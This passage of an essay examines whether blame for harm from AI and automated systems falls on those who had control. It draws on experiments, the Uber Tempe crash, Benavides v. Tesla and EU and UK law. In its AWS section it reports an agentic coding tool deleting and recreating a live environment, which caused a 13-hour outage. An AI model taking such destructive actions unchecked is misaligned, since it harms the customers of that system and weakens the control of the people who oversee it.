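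Training probably could not have enforced the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute either. A model asked to identify the vehicles in a picture usually has no information about whether a person will approve the strike or a weapon will fire by itself. Mass surveillance can likewise consist of thousands of individually ordinary requests to summarise documents. Both restrictions concern how an organisation arranges its work around the model, which is the customer's decision. That is probably one reason Anthropic put them in a contract.

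By the test of information, time, means and authority, Anthropic did not have meaningful control over any particular military use of Claude. It could not see the use or step in. It could only make some uses less likely in advance, for every customer with the same model. It could not direct Claude at a target or compel the Pentagon to use it, and the Pentagon could replace Claude, as it largely did within months.

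Anthropic also had some bargaining power because the Pentagon needed its later models. A customer that has built its work around one supplier's model will want the next version, and the supplier can attach conditions to it. Michael's warning about dependence is more convincing here than his claim that Anthropic might disable a model in battle. An army can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, agreeing in writing which tasks the model will decline, and retaining the version it has already tested.

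The Pentagon has chosen suppliers whose terms it prefers, but those companies still decide what their models will refuse. OpenAI and Google also train their models to answer some requests and decline others, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. To make that decision itself, the Pentagon would have to train its own model or retrain one whose weights it holds, which would make it a builder as well as a user.

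## Does blame fall on those who had control?

The dispute over Claude was about harm that might happen. After an accident, employers, prosecutors and juries have to decide whom to blame, and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that they will often choose an operator who had little control over the outcome. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how often this happens. Experiments can provide part of the answer, because researchers can vary each party's control while keeping the harm the same.

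### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake.

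When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. In the first study, with 786 participants, the difference was about 17 points on 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death. The difference arose because participants were lenient towards the machine. They rated a machine acting as main driver at 57 if a person was supervising it and 68 if another machine was, although it behaved identically.

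Later studies found a smaller difference, of 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles and less than 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people read such articles. Awad and colleagues warned that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers, but a difference of less than 3 points is weak support for that. They also collected their first data in 2017, when few people had experience of automated cars.

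People may be lenient towards a machine only when there is a person to blame instead. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes with a single driver, and they blamed machines more than people. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a person and a machine acted independently. Their participants put more blame on whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine.

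All this tests Elish's claim only indirectly, because the human driver who failed to swerve in the stories by Awad and colleagues could have saved the pedestrian.

### Pilots, commanders and programmers

Experiments on weapons vary the operator's control more directly. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) surveyed a representative sample of the US public about drone strikes that killed civilians by mistake. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator. This is evidence against Elish, because respondents took the operator's reduced control into account. But the survey told them how autonomous the drone was, which the public may not know after a real strike.

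In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends out the aircraft, and either an experienced human or an AI system pilots it.

Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot, though still less responsible than the human pilot. They also held the AI itself morally responsible to a considerable degree. The total responsibility they assigned to the general and the pilot, whether human or AI, was about the same in both versions. People evidently don't react to Sparrow's case as if nobody were responsible. They assign some of the human pilot's share to the general, who decided to send the machine, and some to the machine, even though it cannot answer for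 its actions.

Commanders themselves may feel no less responsible when they give orders to a machine instead of a person. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants who gave orders rated their responsibility at 82 per cent when a robot carried them out and 81 per cent when a person did. Those who only passed on someone else's order rated theirs at 56 per cent.

There is less evidence on builders. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people's blame for an AI system's developer correlated mainly with how unfair they thought the outcome was, while blame for its user correlated more with how harmful they thought it was. People seem to judge developers and users by different standards, neither of which is control.

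### Jurors who cannot blame the machine

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how they reassign it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

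Just over a third of the participants had given the AI some of the fault. In one case, three of them started with the same split of 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. Their second answers were quite different.

| What happened to the AI's 15 per cent | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company took all of it | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
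| It went to the victim and the user, along with some of the company's share | 25 | 30 | 45 |

If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, only the juror in the top row was right. By that standard, some of the AI's blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements (73 per cent). But the juror in the middle row only multiplied each share by 100/85 to bring the total back to 100, which doesn't show bias against the user. If such rescaling is acceptable, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent).

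The lower figure is the better test of Elish's claim because it does not depend on assuming that the company should absorb everything. It suggests that a sizeable minority of jurors would move blame towards the people closest to the harm. Some would move it to the victim, who in a real case could then recover less money. On a loss of $100,000, the juror in the bottom row would cut the recoverable amount from $90,000 to $75,000.

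### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact, and to rely on the operator instead. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.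 Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. Vasquez therefore had real control. But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, and it supervised its operators poorly.

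The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Herzberg's own decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. (The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.)

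Only the safety driver, Vasquez, was convicted over the crash. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. The following year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on confidential terms.

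Vasquez doesn't fit the strict definition of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber got less blame than its control warranted. It decided that the car would not brake, that one distracted person could be the car's only protection, and how closely anyone would check on that person. After the crash, Uber allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work again while its own system was driving, a change no operator could have made.

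### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a civil case, a jury can assign percentages of fault to an operator and a builder. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

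Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

The jurors valued the harm at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, which leads to the figures in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026):

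| | Full value of the harm | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | 33% = $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | 33% = $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | about $243 million |

In some states, joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Under that rule, Tesla might have had to pay all $129 million in compensatory damages on the same verdict. The amount a defendant pays therefore depends heavily on state law as well as on its share of fault for the crash.

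McGee's 67 per cent came to about $86 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury considered him twice as responsible as Tesla, but Tesla owes almost three times the value of his share because of the punitive award, which is meant to punish a defendant's own conduct and deter others.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punitive damages have no legal basis when the driver was mainly responsible. But a company that is only a third responsible for a crash can still have acted recklessly, and the same design decision affects every car it sells. It is fair to ask whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve $200 million in punishment, but its share of the blame isn't enough to decide that.

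The division of fault is roughly what one would expect if blame followed control. McGee had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, and he looked away. Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked and done more to make sure drivers were watching. But these facts do not yield a figure of 33 per cent, and another jury might have chosen 10 or 50. Two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

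The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes a brief in which business groups oppose any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Three state attorneys general have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

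### Amazon's outages

Uber employed both the engineers who built its system and the operator who supervised it. Amazon likewise employs both the builders and the operators when engineers at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use the company's own AI tools. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Financial Times, February 2026) reported that such tools had been involved in at least two outages. In one, in December 2025, engineers let Kiro, a coding tool that can act by itself, change a system that customers used. Kiro deleted and recreated its working environment, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The other outage involved an older tool, Amazon Q Developer.

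Amazon replied that the December outage was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It called the report of a second outage at AWS entirely false.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the AI agent's permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that the agent did it. Both are true, but neither settles who could have prevented the outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and nobody else had to approve their changes. Managers wanted engineers to use the tools more, and the Financial Times reported a target for 80 per cent of developers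 to use AI for coding at least once a week.

"User error" only partly explains the outage. The engineer who let Kiro proceed could have limited or checked its work. But it was up to managers to require a second person's approval for changes to live systems, and Amazon introduced that rule only after the outage. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user rather than the tool.

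As in Elish's account, the explanation protects the technology's reputation. But the consequences for the user were probably much milder than in Tempe. Amazon didn't name the engineer, and because it employs everyone involved, it pays for the failure whichever of them it blames.

### Dividing duties in advance

Lawmakers can assign duties before an accident so that a court does not have to work out afterwards who should have done what. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The provider is usually the builder, and the deployer is usually the operator's employer.

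- *Providers* must manage risks, test the system, write instructions, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also monitor how it performs after sale.
- *Deployers* must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control, and stop using it if it seems to present a serious risk. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

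The Act puts these duties on organisations, not on the clerk at the screen, which should make it harder to use the clerk as a scapegoat. Its list of what an overseer needs is close to a test of meaningful control, although it does not expressly mention time. Duties also shift when control does, as when a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

These rules do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

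Compensation is a separate matter from blame. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products released from 9 December 2026, an injured person will have to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update, so its liability lasts as long as it can change the product. Nguyen and colleagues note that in the United States, a law Colorado passed in 2026 apportions fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

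Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the operator. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for example for dangerous driving. If the user needs to take over, the car must give enough warning, and a user who doesn't respond in time loses this protection. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

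The British rule ties responsibility to control more closely than the outcome in Tempe did, but it would not have helped McGee because it covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone watching. Drivers of systems like Autopilot, which need constant supervision, remain responsible for everything the car does, even though they are the drivers most likely to lose concentration. The Act at least makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

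### Military contractors

American law can move responsibility in the opposite direction, from a builder to its customer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a father sued the maker of a military helicopter after his son, a Marine co-pilot, drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

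1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This defence matches liability to control fairly well. If the government chose the design, the supplier should not have to pay for that choice, and the third condition gives suppliers a reason to pass on what they know. But courts generally do not let members of the armed forces sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If the defence also protects the supplier, an injured soldier may have nobody to sue.

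In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to extend the defence. A suicide bomber who worked on a US base in Afghanistan had wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, in 2016, and Hencely sued the contractor Fluor for negligence. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026) reports that the court voted six to three to let the suit continue. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* explains that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed the conduct at issue, but Hencely accused Fluor of acting against the government's instructions.

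Under the ruling, a company that builds an AI targeting system to the Pentagon's detailed specification can probably still use the defence. A company that decides for itself how to train the model it sells to the Pentagon would have a weaker claim to the defence, because the government never specified how the model should behave.

### Why court cases are not a fair sample

Blame follows control only loosely. In Tempe and Key Largo, the operators who received most of the blame could have prevented the harm, so these cases do not support the strongest version of Elish's claim. The convictions of subpostmasters based on Horizon's figures support it much better, and Petrov's reprimand is a milder example. How much blame builders receive depends more on who judges them than on how much they controlled. Prosecutors in Arizona charged only the operator, while a civil jury in Florida made the builder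 pay damages.

Cases that reach a verdict are unusual, so they are not a reliable measure of how often operators take the blame. Most disputes settle, particularly when both sides can predict the result. A trial is more likely when the facts are finely balanced or one side badly misjudges its chances. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the *Benavides* case for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. It had settled another fatal Autopilot case in 2024, just before the trial, so no jury divided the fault.

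Settlements also make builders' responsibility less visible. Uber's payment to Herzberg's family is confidential, while Vasquez's conviction is public. Counting only convictions and verdicts therefore tends to overstate operators' share of the burden.

Other cases never begin, which can completely hide the responsibility of builders and commanders. Near misses leave nobody with damages to claim. People harmed by a system may not know that it was the cause, or may be unable to get the records to prove it, as happened to the subpostmasters for years. In war, the law itself often prevents a case. The statute that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims from combat and claims that arise abroad, so the families of the children who died in Minab have almost no chance of getting an American court to decide who was responsible.
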